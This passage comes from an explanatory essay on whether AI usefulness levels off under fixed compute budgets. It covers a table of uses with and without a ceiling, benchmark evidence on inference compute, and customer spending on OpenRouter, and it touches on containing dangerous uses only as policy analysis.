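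Thompson's team calls the same period a "governance window" because governments still have only a few developers to regulate, but warns that small groups could accumulate power during it.

### Which uses have a ceiling

Whether a fixed budget is eventually good enough therefore depends on the use and on what the user would pay more for. The table extends Fogelson and colleagues' examples to some common uses.

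| Use | What matters to the user | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Transcribing a recording | share of words right | yes |
| Sorting mail or filling in forms | share of cases right | yes |
| Short programming jobs that a person checks | success rate | yes |
| Teaching school mathematics | correct, clear explanations | probably |
| Running a software project unattended | length and difficulty of the job | none known |
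| Proving new theorems | difficulty of the problem | none known |
| Outbidding or out-arguing a rival who also uses AI | being better than the rival | none |
| Guiding a novice through making a weapon | whether the instructions work | yes |
| Attacking networks that someone is defending | being better than the defence | none |

Majumdar (2026) argues in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* that every generative task has a limit on reliability that no model can exceed. This limit can be below 100%. For example, if a recording is too noisy for anyone to make out a word, spending more on a model won't recover it.

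A ceiling on useful ability makes dangerous uses harder to contain, because developers with fixed budgets will eventually reach it too. Once a model can reliably guide a novice through making a weapon, for example, further improvement adds little to the harm. Export controls on chips could then delay the spread of that capability but not prevent it. Where attackers face active defenders, limits on compute could preserve a lasting advantage for the better-equipped side, which helps only if that side is defending.

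Programming, synthetic biology and persuasion are harder to place, and Fogelson and colleagues leave the question open. One kind of evidence is whether extra compute still improves results. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) let models work for longer than testers usually allow. Going from 1 million to 10 million tokens added 11.7 points, give or take 11, on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. On SWE-Bench Pro, a programming test, nearly doubling the budget to 30 million tokens added 0.3 points. A far larger budget also added 0.3 points on HealthBench, which scores answers to medical questions.

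A flat curve alone doesn't prove that a use of AI has a ceiling, because the ceiling may exist only in the test. HealthBench scores would stop rising once models had learned everything its graders reward, even if better advice could still save patients. Researchers could check by tracking what happens to patients who get advice from weaker and stronger models. Ideally, one developer would train all the models with the same methods on budgets of, say, one, ten and a hundred units, since comparing different companies' models mixes the effect of spending with that of skill. For persuasion, such an experiment would count how many listeners change their minds, first after hearing one model and then after hearing two models argue opposite sides. Results could level off when one model speaks alone, while the larger model keeps winning the debates.

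Customers' spending is evidence too. On OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, Raman and colleagues found that 70% of the tokens they could match went to models within 150 rating points of the leader. A model 150 points behind loses about 70% of direct comparisons, so many customers already accept models clearly short of the best. The effective number of developers they use also grew 2.7-fold between January 2025 and August 2026. If weaker models could do most work as well as the best ones, customers would eventually stop paying extra for better models. The leaders could then no longer afford to triple their budgets, and the gap in spending would stop growing as well. That had not happened by August 2026, when OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue was still growing rapidly.
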